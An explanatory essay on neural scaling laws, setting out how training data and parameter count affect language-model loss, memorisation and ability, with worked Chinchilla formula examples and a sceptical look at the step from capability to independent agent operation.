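# Whether language models grow more capable with more training data and more connections, and what that implies for independent operation

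## The claim, its four steps and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The network is a long calculation arranged in layers, loosely inspired by the brain, and billions of adjustable numbers determine its output. Developers start with random values for these numbers, and an automatic procedure corrects them against an enormous quantity of text until the predictions become good.

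Since 2019, the largest models with published sizes have become more than a thousand times bigger, and developers now train on roughly ten thousand times as much text. Models have also gone from writing passable paragraphs to producing new results in mathematics. A popular explanation is that a model learns more as it takes in more data and forms more connections, and becomes able to act on its own once it has learned enough.

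Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, gave a well-known version of the claim in CBS News's *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023). He estimated that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet said the chatbot knows far more than a person. On this view, predicting the next word very accurately takes intelligence. Hinton also worried about systems that write and run their own computer code. In Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), Veronika Samborska makes the case about data and size, but not independence. Samborska writes that bigger systems trained on more data tend to perform better and sometimes gain abilities that smaller ones lacked, such as adding three-digit numbers.

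Hinton's comparison does not quite fit the popular account. If the number of connections alone determined how much knowledge a network holds, the brain would hold a hundred times more than the chatbot. Hinton instead concluded that chatbots may have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections. How many connections a network has is a separate question from what training has put into them.

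The popular account also runs several claims together. Laid out as an argument, it has four steps:

1. More training data and more parameters (the technical name for the connections) lower a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text it has not seen.
2. Lower loss brings new abilities, such as arithmetic or programming.
3. Greater ability lengthens the tasks that a model can complete unaided.
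4. That is enough for independent operation, in which a model carries out a task while no person directs, corrects or approves the steps.

Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the next. Researchers can measure loss precisely and fit formulas to it, but they can't tell from loss alone whether a model can do algebra. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, defends the link from loss to ability but concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The step from long tasks to independent operation is a different kind of claim, because it assumes that ability is enough for independence. Independence can also require permission, which a newly qualified surgeon may lack despite having the skill to operate alone.

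The argument fails if any of its four steps fails. Its conclusion could still be true, though, because models might become independent by some means other than more data and greater size. There are signs of such an alternative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from additional training after the first stage and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less computation in its first stage of training than its predecessor did.

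### Tokens, parameters and prediction

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three English words make about four tokens on average, according to Our World in Data. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and its whole task is to assign each token a probability of coming next.

Clubic's French explainer *Un paramètre d'IA, qu'est-ce que c'est* gives the example of a network continuing the words "Paris is the capital of". The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, with a high one for "France" and very low ones for tokens that do not fit. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. A thousand-word essay takes more than a thousand such rounds.

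A parameter is one of the numbers this calculation uses, such as 0.018 or −0.42. Most parameters are weights. A weight multiplies a value as it passes from one unit of the network to another, which sets how strongly the first unit affects the second. This is why people speak of connections and their strengths. A smaller number of parameters are biases, which add to a value instead of multiplying it. The online explainer *Parameters* compares weights and biases to the slope and intercept of a straight line, with billions of them stacked in layers.

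As Clubic points out, a piece of knowledge depends on the combined effect of a great many parameters, so no single parameter holds "Paris". The same parameter can also take part in calculations that have little to do with one another. A single artificial neuron may use many parameters, so a parameter is not the same as a neuron. The University of New Mexico gives a rough breakdown for a typical mid-sized model. About half the parameters are in feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and about 38% are in attention layers, which let one token draw on information from others. Another 5 to 10% make up a table with a starting list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary.

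### Loss and pretraining

Suppose the text really does continue with "France", and a half-trained model gives that token a probability of 0.5. The loss on the token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability:

loss = −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.69

After more training the model gives the same token a probability of 0.8, and the loss falls:

loss = −ln(0.8) ≈ 0.22

The loss on a token is zero if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, and about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01, so very low probabilities for correct tokens raise the loss sharply. Researchers average this over a large body of text that the model has not seen, and call the result the model's loss, or cross-entropy. They use a logarithm because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn a product into a sum. A low average loss therefore means that the model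 assigns a high probability to real text.

Some researchers report perplexity instead of loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and in the example it drops from 2 to 1.25. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens. Loss on ordinary text cannot reach zero because a sentence can usually continue in more than one sensible way, and Pachocki notes in OpenAI's post that nobody knows the lowest loss possible.

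Pretraining, the first stage of training, consists of repeatedly lowering this number. At each step, the training software runs a batch of text through the network and computes the loss. It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced the loss, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is the token that actually comes next. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, reports that its model with 7 billion parameters went through 1.1 million steps of about 20 million tokens each, for a total of about 21.9 trillion tokens.

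### Adding parameters and adjusting them

That model had 7 billion parameters throughout training. Engineers set the parameter count before training begins, when they choose the number of layers and their width, and training changes only the parameters' values. So it is ordinarily wrong to say that a model "forms more connections" as it takes in data. To get more connections, engineers build and train a larger network, as OpenAI did in going from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

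The popular picture is partly right. A weight close to zero has almost no influence, and training can increase it until one unit strongly affects another, which looks very much like a new connection. But the weight was there from the start. Hinton corrected a similar idea about the brain in a conversation with the comedian Jon Stewart, transcribed by The Singju Post. Stewart suggested that a person who sees something new makes new connections between brain cells, and Hinton answered that learning changes the strengths of connections.

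Developers sometimes attach new parts to a trained network. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how engineers at DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models, pretrained the main network and then separately trained an additional module that speeds up text generation. Here too, the number of parameters grew because engineers added them, not because the network was trained on more data.

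Data and parameters are separate quantities, and a developer sets both. The sizes in the popular account come largely from two older OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Technically's *model parameters* lists their parameter counts, and Our World in Data gives an estimate of the size of GPT-2's training text. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reported about 300 billion training tokens. For current models, the best figures come from companies that let anyone download their models' parameters, such as DeepSeek, which described an earlier and larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

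| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (historical) | 2019 | 1.5 billion | about 4 billion (estimate) |
| GPT-3 (historical) | 2020 | 175 billion | about 300 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 748 billion | 45 trillion, including images |

Larger open models exist, such as K3, which Kimi (2026) announced at 2.8 trillion parameters. Larger models are not always trained on more data. The largest model in *K2-Horizon*, with 375 billion parameters, was trained on about 15.1 trillion tokens, fewer than the model with 7 billion parameters.

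The two DeepSeek models show why parameter count alone is a poor guide to capability. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the newer model, straight after pretraining, roughly equals V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the parameters. (The fraction is nearer a half if 196 billion parameters in a separate memory component are included.) The newer model also had more training data, which DeepSeek considers better in quality, and a changed design, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of these. Both models use only a small part of their parameters on each token: 49 billion in V4-Pro, and 8 or 16 billion in V4.1-Flash, depending on whether it is processing input or generating output.

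### From a trained model to an agent

After pretraining, a model continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since both occur in its training data. Developers therefore train it further, partly on examples of good responses and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and a scoring procedure rates the attempts. The training software then adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely.

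The result still only produces text. To make an agent of it, developers connect the model to tools and run it in a loop, with ordinary software (often called scaffolding) in between. Take the task of repairing a program that fails one of its tests:

1. The scaffolding gives the model the goal and a description of the tools, for example a command that runs the tests.
2. The model produces text that contains a command.
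3. The scaffolding carries out the command and adds the result, perhaps an error message, to the text so far.
4. The model computes its next output from this longer text, which may be an edit to the program or another command.

The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the scaffolding reaches a limit on time or cost. Every action still comes from next-token prediction, but part of the text now comes from the outside world. The record can become very long, which is partly why the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* can take in up to a million tokens at once. No person needs to intervene between rounds, although someone chose the goal and the tools and decided what the commands may access.

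An agent's parameters normally stay the same during a task, so it does not learn from the work as a new employee would. The text grows as the task proceeds, and the model can avoid repeating an error because the error is in the record. Once the software discards the record, the lesson is lost. *A primer on key AI LLM concepts*, from Tom's Hardware, states that weights cannot change without retraining. A developer may well use records of past conversations to train a later version, but that is a new round of training, which the developer decides on.

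Cost partly explains the freeze, but *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that certification is the larger obstacle. Between release and retirement, a model accumulates test results, security reviews and sometimes an external approval, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. A model that altered itself in use would no longer be the one the reviewers examined. The paper proposes a way for a released model to keep updating within limits fixed in advance. It lists eight links needed to support the proposal, one of which is still open.

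Other researchers study learning that leaves the parameters unchanged, as in *Learning on the Job* (2026), where agents learn from feedback after release. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the move from one-time pretraining to continual learning as its central problem. *DeepSeek-V4* lists learning during use among the "future paradigms" still to explore. With most models in service today, the surrounding software keeps any experience gained during use in notes and records outside the network.

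## How prediction error falls as data and connections are added

Of the four steps, the first has the firmest evidence. Researchers have trained thousands of networks of different sizes on different amounts of text, and the loss falls along a smooth curve that fits a short formula. The curve is a power law:

error = c / x^k

In this formula, x is the amount of data or the number of parameters, c is a constant, and the exponent k sets how fast the error falls. Each doubling of x reduces the error by the same proportion, which is about 5% of what remains when k = 0.07. Each doubling also requires adding twice as much data or twice as many parameters as the one before, so the error keeps falling, but each further reduction takes more. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a power law is a straight line with steepness k.

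### The first measurements

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu looked for such curves in real tasks. They took leading network designs for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They cut each training set into portions, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the network size that did best on each portion. The image and speech networks ranged from 89,000 to 193 million parameters, and the project used about 50 years of processor time. In all four areas, error fell as a power law with more data, once there was enough for a network to do better than guessing.

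The slopes were much shallower than expected. Earlier theory mostly predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, and at 0.5, four times the data halves the error. For models that predict words, the team measured an exponent of about 0.066, at which halving the error takes roughly 39,000 times the data. Better network designs lowered the whole line but barely changed its slope, which suggested that the slope depends more on the task and its data than on the network.

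Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did similar experiments with transformers, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the vocabulary table, and their training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data. Doubling the parameters therefore lowered the loss by about 5%, and doubling the data by about 6%, but only while the other input was plentiful. The gains shrank when one grew and the other stayed fixed.

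The arrangement of the connections mattered much less than their number. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, with little effect on loss. This supports the popular account on one point, that the number of connections, though a crude measure, predicts loss, at least among networks of the same general design trained in the same way.

The group also calculated where its formulas would contradict each other. At around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, one formula predicted a lower loss than another allowed for so little data, so the laws had to break down at or before that point. The contradiction came from the group's advice to increase data only slowly as models grew, which stood for two years.

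### How Chinchilla changed the balance

The compute for pretraining is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so on a fixed budget a larger model must train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase in compute on model size. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model about 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much data. Developers broadly followed this advice. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet neither was trained on more text than GPT-3's 300 billion tokens.

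Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million parameters to more than 16 billion, and estimated the best balance in three ways:

1. They trained each size of model for several different lengths of time, then picked out the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the model within each. Loss traced a valley, with models that were too small on one side and models that had seen too little text on the other.
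3. They fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs.

All three methods indicated that parameters and data should grow in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the compute, the model should be about three times larger and trained on about three times as much data. At the scale of the largest models of the time, this came to about 20 tokens per parameter.

To test the prediction, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its training data. Its loss was lower than Gopher's on every part of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and it did better on most benchmarks. The team warned that a model trained on so much more text is more likely to have seen some of the test text. They had only these two runs to compare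 at that scale.

The two groups disagreed partly because they ran their experiments differently. Training software usually follows a schedule that makes large adjustments to the parameters at first and smaller ones towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule of the same length for every model. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that a loss measured partway through such a schedule is higher than it would have been if the schedule had ended at that point, which distorts the comparison between long and short runs. Most of the models in the earlier study were also very small. Porian and colleagues later attributed the disagreement to other details, including whether to count the computation in the network's last layer.

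The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is now mostly of historical interest. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use also has to pay to run the model, so a smaller model trained for far longer can be cheaper overall. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model was trained on more than 3,000 tokens per parameter.

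### The formula, with an example

The formula from the third method is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from training runs.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term, A/N^a, is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, which longer training would not remove. The third, B/D^b, is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

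Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla itself, these give

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Changing N or D shows what more of each would have bought:

| Model | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla as trained | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
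| Twice the data | 0.083 | 0.134 | 1.91 |
| Twice the parameters | 0.066 | 0.163 | 1.92 |
| Twice both | 0.066 | 0.134 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited data, same parameters | 0.083 | 0 | 1.77 |
| Unlimited parameters, same data | 0 | 0.163 | 1.85 |

When prediction error falls from 1.94 to 1.91, the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 3% higher. That is a tiny gain for a single token, but the gains multiply over a passage. For a thousand tokens, the probability that the model gives to the real text becomes about three trillion times higher.

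The last two rows show why increasing one input stops helping when the other stays fixed. More text shrinks only the data term, so the loss of a model with 70 billion parameters cannot fall below 1.77, however much text is added. Similarly, adding parameters cannot bring the loss below 1.85 if the training data stays at 1.4 trillion tokens.

Well before those limits, equal gains require very large increases in scale. Suppose a developer keeps the model at Chinchilla's size and lowers the loss in steps of 0.03 by adding data alone. The first step takes 2.1 times the original data. The second multiplies the training set by a further 2.5, the third by 3.4, the fourth by 6.6 and the fifth by about 70, which brings it to some 8,000 times its original size. A sixth step is impossible because less than 0.03 of the data term remains.

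Increasing data and connections together prevents a shortage of either from stalling improvement, but doubling both takes four times the compute and removes only about a fifth of the loss above its lower limit.

### What later fits revised

The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed that the formula implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The reported margins of error were also implausibly narrow and would have required some 600,000 training runs.

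The original data were not public, so the researchers reconstructed 240 of the runs from a graph in the paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of a point and its loss from the point's colour. They found two faults. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. More seriously, the original team's fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer, because they had averaged the errors where they should have added them up. The original team confirmed this. The corrected formula is

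L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

and its best ratio is about 20, in line with the other two methods.

Putting Chinchilla's numbers into the new formula gives a loss of about 1.97, and doubling either the data or the parameters gives about 1.96. So the apparent advantage of data over parameters in the table came from the faulty fit. The two formulas' predictions for the same model also differ by nearly 0.04, which is more than either doubling lowers the loss. The curve kept its general shape after the correction, but comparing one more doubling of data with one more doubling of parameters involves differences close to the formula's margin of error.

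Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, identified a more general problem with training all test models at the same ratio of data to parameters, such as the Chinchilla rule's 20 tokens per parameter. At a fixed ratio, data doubles whenever parameters double. Because the two exponents are close, the two penalty terms shrink almost in step, and a large parameter term with a small data term fits the results about as well as the reverse. The formula may still predict the error of a larger model at the same ratio, but it becomes unreliable at other ratios, so it is a poor guide to what more data would do without more connections.

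The researchers proved this for four common formulas and then trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million parameters. Formulas fitted to more varied combinations of size and data better predicted the results of models left out of the fit in 97.3% of comparisons. The researchers also checked 24 published experimental designs, and 13 failed their test for separating the two terms, though most of the failures were not severe. The Chinchilla design passed easily because its runs covered ratios from about 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter, and its problem came from the fitting rather than the choice of models.

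Even the form of the equation is still unsettled. In the Chinchilla formula, doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size, because the terms for data and model size are added together. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the effects of data and model size depend on each other, so a larger model gains more from the same extra text. *Skaling* (2026) combines this dependence with Chinchilla's exponents. On one large set of training runs, its error in predicting models larger than those used in the fit was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, but this advantage almost vanished at the far end of the range.

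More generally, *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that ordinary choices about training and curve fitting can change a study's conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to repeat the work. These disputes are about how much each input contributes and how far the curve can be trusted beyond the data, not about whether loss falls as both inputs grow.

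### Why the curve is a power law

Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory to explain their curves. A curve that has held so far may not hold at the next scale, and a theory would help researchers predict where it will fail.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed a geometric explanation for why error falls as parameters are added. In their account, a network represents each passage of text as a point in an abstract space, with similar passages close together. It then in effect divides this space into small regions and uses a simple approximation within each. More parameters allow more and smaller regions.

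How much this helps depends on the number of dimensions, d, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which texts differ that matter for predicting the next token. Halving the width of the regions takes twice as many of them along a line, four times as many on a flat surface, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. If the approximation in each region is a straight-line one, its error shrinks with the square of the region's width. The loss above the floor depends on the square of that error, so it shrinks with the fourth power of the width. Together these give

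loss above the floor ∝ 1/N^(4/d)

A high dimension therefore means a shallow slope. It also means that even a modest improvement in resolution requires an enormous increase in model size, which would explain why the power law continues over so many orders of magnitude.

The slopes closely matched 4/d in an artificial test where the researchers trained "student" networks of various sizes to reproduce the outputs of "teacher" networks with random weights and a chosen number of inputs. The match was poor for language models. The exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but measurements inside GPT-type models gave at least 90. This is still technically consistent with the theory, which treats 4/d as a minimum that data with a simple structure can exceed. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34, which describes the loss above the floor, widens the gap because it would imply only about 12 dimensions.

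In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extended the geometric argument to data. With more examples, any new case lies closer to one the network has already seen, but the distance shrinks more slowly when the number of dimensions, d, is larger. The data exponent should therefore also vary inversely with d. This differs from the case where either the amount of data or the number of connections is fixed and the other is already very large. The loss then approaches its limit with an exponent of 1, whatever the dataset.

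Experiments with several designs and datasets showed both kinds of behaviour. Artificial data again matched the predicted link between slope and dimension well, while standard image collections matched it less clearly. Using different images, or adding noise to them, changed the slope considerably, but merging the categories the network had to recognise did not. This agrees with Baidu's earlier finding that the slope depends mainly on the data.

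*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a rival explanation based on separate skills rather than smooth geometry. It assumes that prediction depends on many small pieces of knowledge or skill, each of which a network either has or lacks. Completing "2534 + 7261 =" requires addition, for instance, while other text requires a particular fact. Networks learn the most frequently useful skills first. If the usefulness of skills follows a power law, with a few needed constantly and many needed rarely, the loss from the skills not yet learned also follows a power law.

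Suppose the kth skill on the list is useful for a fraction of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant. After a network has learned the first n skills, its remaining loss is the sum over all later skills, which is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N, and the parameter exponent is α. A network also needs a minimum number of examples to learn each skill, and later skills appear less often in the data, so n grows more slowly than D and the data exponent is α/(α+1).

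To check that the mechanism could work, the researchers built an artificial task from 500 small puzzles, some far more common than others. Networks learned each puzzle rather abruptly, generally starting with the common ones, but the average error over all 500 followed a smooth power law.

Results from real language models were mixed. The researchers examined the loss on individual tokens in Pythia, a family of open models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the vocabulary table. Some tokens improved suddenly at a particular model size, but most improved at several sizes, which fits the theory only if predicting a typical token draws on many skills at once. They also automatically sorted tokens into groups that seemed to need the same skill, and tentatively found that the group sizes roughly followed the expected power law. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition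 of Quantized Units* (2026), later work that splits the loss by groups of examples has also found breakthroughs that the average conceals.

The theory is weakest in how it relates its two exponents. It requires the data exponent to be smaller than the parameter exponent. From Chinchilla's original parameter exponent of 0.34, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25, close to the published 0.28. In the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the parameter exponent is 0.35, so the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.26, but the corrected value is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern for training steps, where the theory usually predicts too small an exponent.

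*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained models to predict random walks, which are sequences made by stepping at random around a network of linked points. The resulting power laws fitted nearly as well as those for natural language, and sometimes better, so the curve does not depend on anything specific to human writing. According to the paper, leaving out the floor, E, can also make an exponent look less than half its true size. This may partly explain why the 2020 exponents, which came from formulas with no floor, are so much smaller than Chinchilla's.

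Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the data exponent from two measurements of the text: how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens fades as they get further apart, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the preceding context gets longer. The prediction, which had no adjustable constants, closely matched the measured exponents for GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on two collections of text, one of them simple stories. This is the most direct success so far, but it covers only the case where data is the bottleneck and does not explain the exponent for parameters.

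### An average over familiar text

These laws predict only the average error on text that resembles the training text. Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the result carries over to other text by training models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then measuring the loss on books, Wikipedia and other web pages. The loss was somewhat higher there than on text like the training pages, but the two fell in parallel as the models grew. However, all of these sources are ordinary writing, and the pattern may not hold for material that is rare or absent in training.

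Average loss also hides where a model improved. A model could lower its loss by a hundredth by getting better at algebra or at guessing which surname follows a first name, and the formula would not distinguish between the two. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that two models with the same average loss can have quite different errors on individual tokens, and that performance on particular tasks may rise, level off or get worse while the average falls smoothly. Kaplan and colleagues had made a similar point by comparison with an economy, whose smooth growth doesn't show which inventions are behind it.

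## What more connections add

A larger network can store more of its training data, and researchers can measure how much more. Separating storage from general skill is difficult, because a model that correctly completes "2 + 2 =" may have stored the answer or learned to add.

### Measuring storage with random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models on strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Such strings contain no grammar or facts, so a model can predict one better than chance only if it has stored some of it.

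It takes 11 bits to pick out one of 2,048 equally likely tokens, so each string contains 704 bits of information. A model that has memorised the string gives each correct token a probability close to 1, which leaves almost nothing to specify. The number of bits saved is the amount memorised. (This is the loss again, with logarithms to base 2.)

The group trained networks of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger collections of strings. Networks that were large enough memorised the small collections completely. As the collections grew, the amount they memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One network with 6.9 million parameters reached its limit at about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 strings. Storing each parameter with 32 binary digits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 bits to 3.8, so most of the extra digits held no data. These figures are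 lower bounds, because training does not always find the best parameter values.

The evidence that capacity grows in proportion to parameter count is stronger than the evidence for the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar test with random labels. Capacity again rose roughly in a straight line with parameter count, but at only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

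Useful facts take up more room than random tokens. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people and trained models on short biographies of them. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, which together with a pronoun come to about 48 bits. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, or one person for every 24 parameters, leaving aside the names. After some further training, they could also answer questions about these people, so they had learned more than how to recite the biographies. The researchers estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

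That rate required about 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven parts of worthless text for every part of useful text, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge at the same 100 exposures. Putting a marker in front of the useful passages, like the name of a reliable website, reduced the loss to a factor of two. How much useful knowledge a model stores therefore depends on its training text as well as its number of parameters.

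### Why a large model has to generalise

Morris and colleagues mention a model from Meta's Llama 3 family with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store

8 billion × 3.6 ≈ 29 billion bits

Ordinary text takes fewer bits per token than random strings because much of it is predictable. Even so, a model with Chinchilla's loss of about 1.94 needs another 2.8 bits per token to reproduce a text exactly. For the whole training set, that comes to

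15 trillion × 2.8 ≈ 42 trillion bits

This is about 1,500 times the model's capacity, so if the parameters only stored text, they could hold about 0.07% of the training set word for word. The model can lower its loss on the rest only by learning things that help with many passages, such as grammar, widely repeated facts or the rules of addition.

Morris and colleagues saw this change when they repeated their experiment with web pages. Models trained on few pages memorised them individually. As the amount of text approached a model's capacity, its predictions on unseen pages got worse. Once the text exceeded that capacity, the predictions improved rapidly, possibly because a network without room to store each passage separately has to reuse the same parameters for several. With the largest training sets, the models completed training passages about as often as unseen ones.

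More data and more parameters both lower the loss, but a larger network memorises more of a given text, while a larger training set leaves less room for each passage. The experiment excluded duplicates, but real training sets repeat famous passages many times. Storing those passages lowers the loss enough that a model may well be able to recite them.

### Total and active parameters

An ordinary, or dense, network uses every parameter to process every token. Most of the largest open models now use a mixture-of-experts design instead. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that this design replaces a feed-forward layer with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a gating function that sends each token to a few of them.

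Kimi's K3 has 896 experts in nearly every layer. The gating function selects 16 of them for each token, and two more process every token. As a result, only 104 billion of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, about 4%, are active for each token, and which ones are active may change from one token to the next.

Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the time spent on arithmetic depends on a model's active parameters, whereas the hardware must hold and fetch the total. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore store as much as a very large network while doing roughly the arithmetic of a much smaller one, but its developer still has to pay for enough memory to hold all the parameters.

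The amount of knowledge a model stores depends mostly on its total number of parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a dense model stored only 1.3 times as much as a model with 32 experts and the same total, although the model with experts used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time. Reasoning seems to depend more on the number of active parameters. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) compared memorising a phone book with finding the shortest path through an unfamiliar network of points. Extra experts helped with the phone book but not consistently with the paths, where the number of active parameters better predicted performance.

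*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested how accurately a simple classifier could classify statements as true or false from a model's internal state. Two mixture-of-experts models scored between dense models matching their active size and dense models matching their total size, somewhat closer to the latter.

The test results in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* show a similar division between knowledge and skill. These are scores after pretraining, before any further training:

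| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Obscure facts (SimpleQA-Verified) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 30.1% | 69.5% |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus a 196-billion memory component | 8 or 16 billion | 42.3% | 79.4% |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 55.2% | 76.8% |

Factual recall rises with total size. V4-Pro leads the smaller V4.1-Flash by 13 points on obscure facts, but the two are about equal on several broader tests of knowledge, and V4.1-Flash is ahead in programming. *DeepSeek-V4* also reports a large gap in knowledge between V4-Flash and V4-Pro, and attributes it to parameter count.

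### Ability per parameter

Small models keep catching up with large ones, so parameter count is not a good measure of ability. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how fast this happens. They trained a series of reference models and estimated how large a reference model would have to be to match a given model's test scores. They then divided that size by the model's real size to get its capability density. A model with 2 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3.

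Among 29 open models tested on five benchmarks, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched or beat the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model released four months earlier. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. Their reference models all had fewer than a billion parameters, so they extrapolated the effective sizes of larger models.

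At that rate, density would grow more than a thousandfold in three years. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives an example of much slower growth, in which a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. That is a tenfold increase, though the newer model might outperform the older one on harder tests. Either way, a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its capability unless we know what year the model is from.

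Li mainly argues that this progress has left out factual knowledge. Better training can fit a method of reasoning into fewer parameters, but nobody can work out the year an obscure museum opened, so a model has to store it. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and used them to test open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of size. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer ones did not score detectably better than older ones of the same size. In mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count again predicted the score better than the active parameter count.

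An individual model's score indicates its size only to within a factor of about three either way. Still, the overall trend is the best evidence that extra parameters add something that better methods have not yet replaced. It is less clear how much this matters for independent operation, because an agent with a search tool can look up many of the facts its model lacks.

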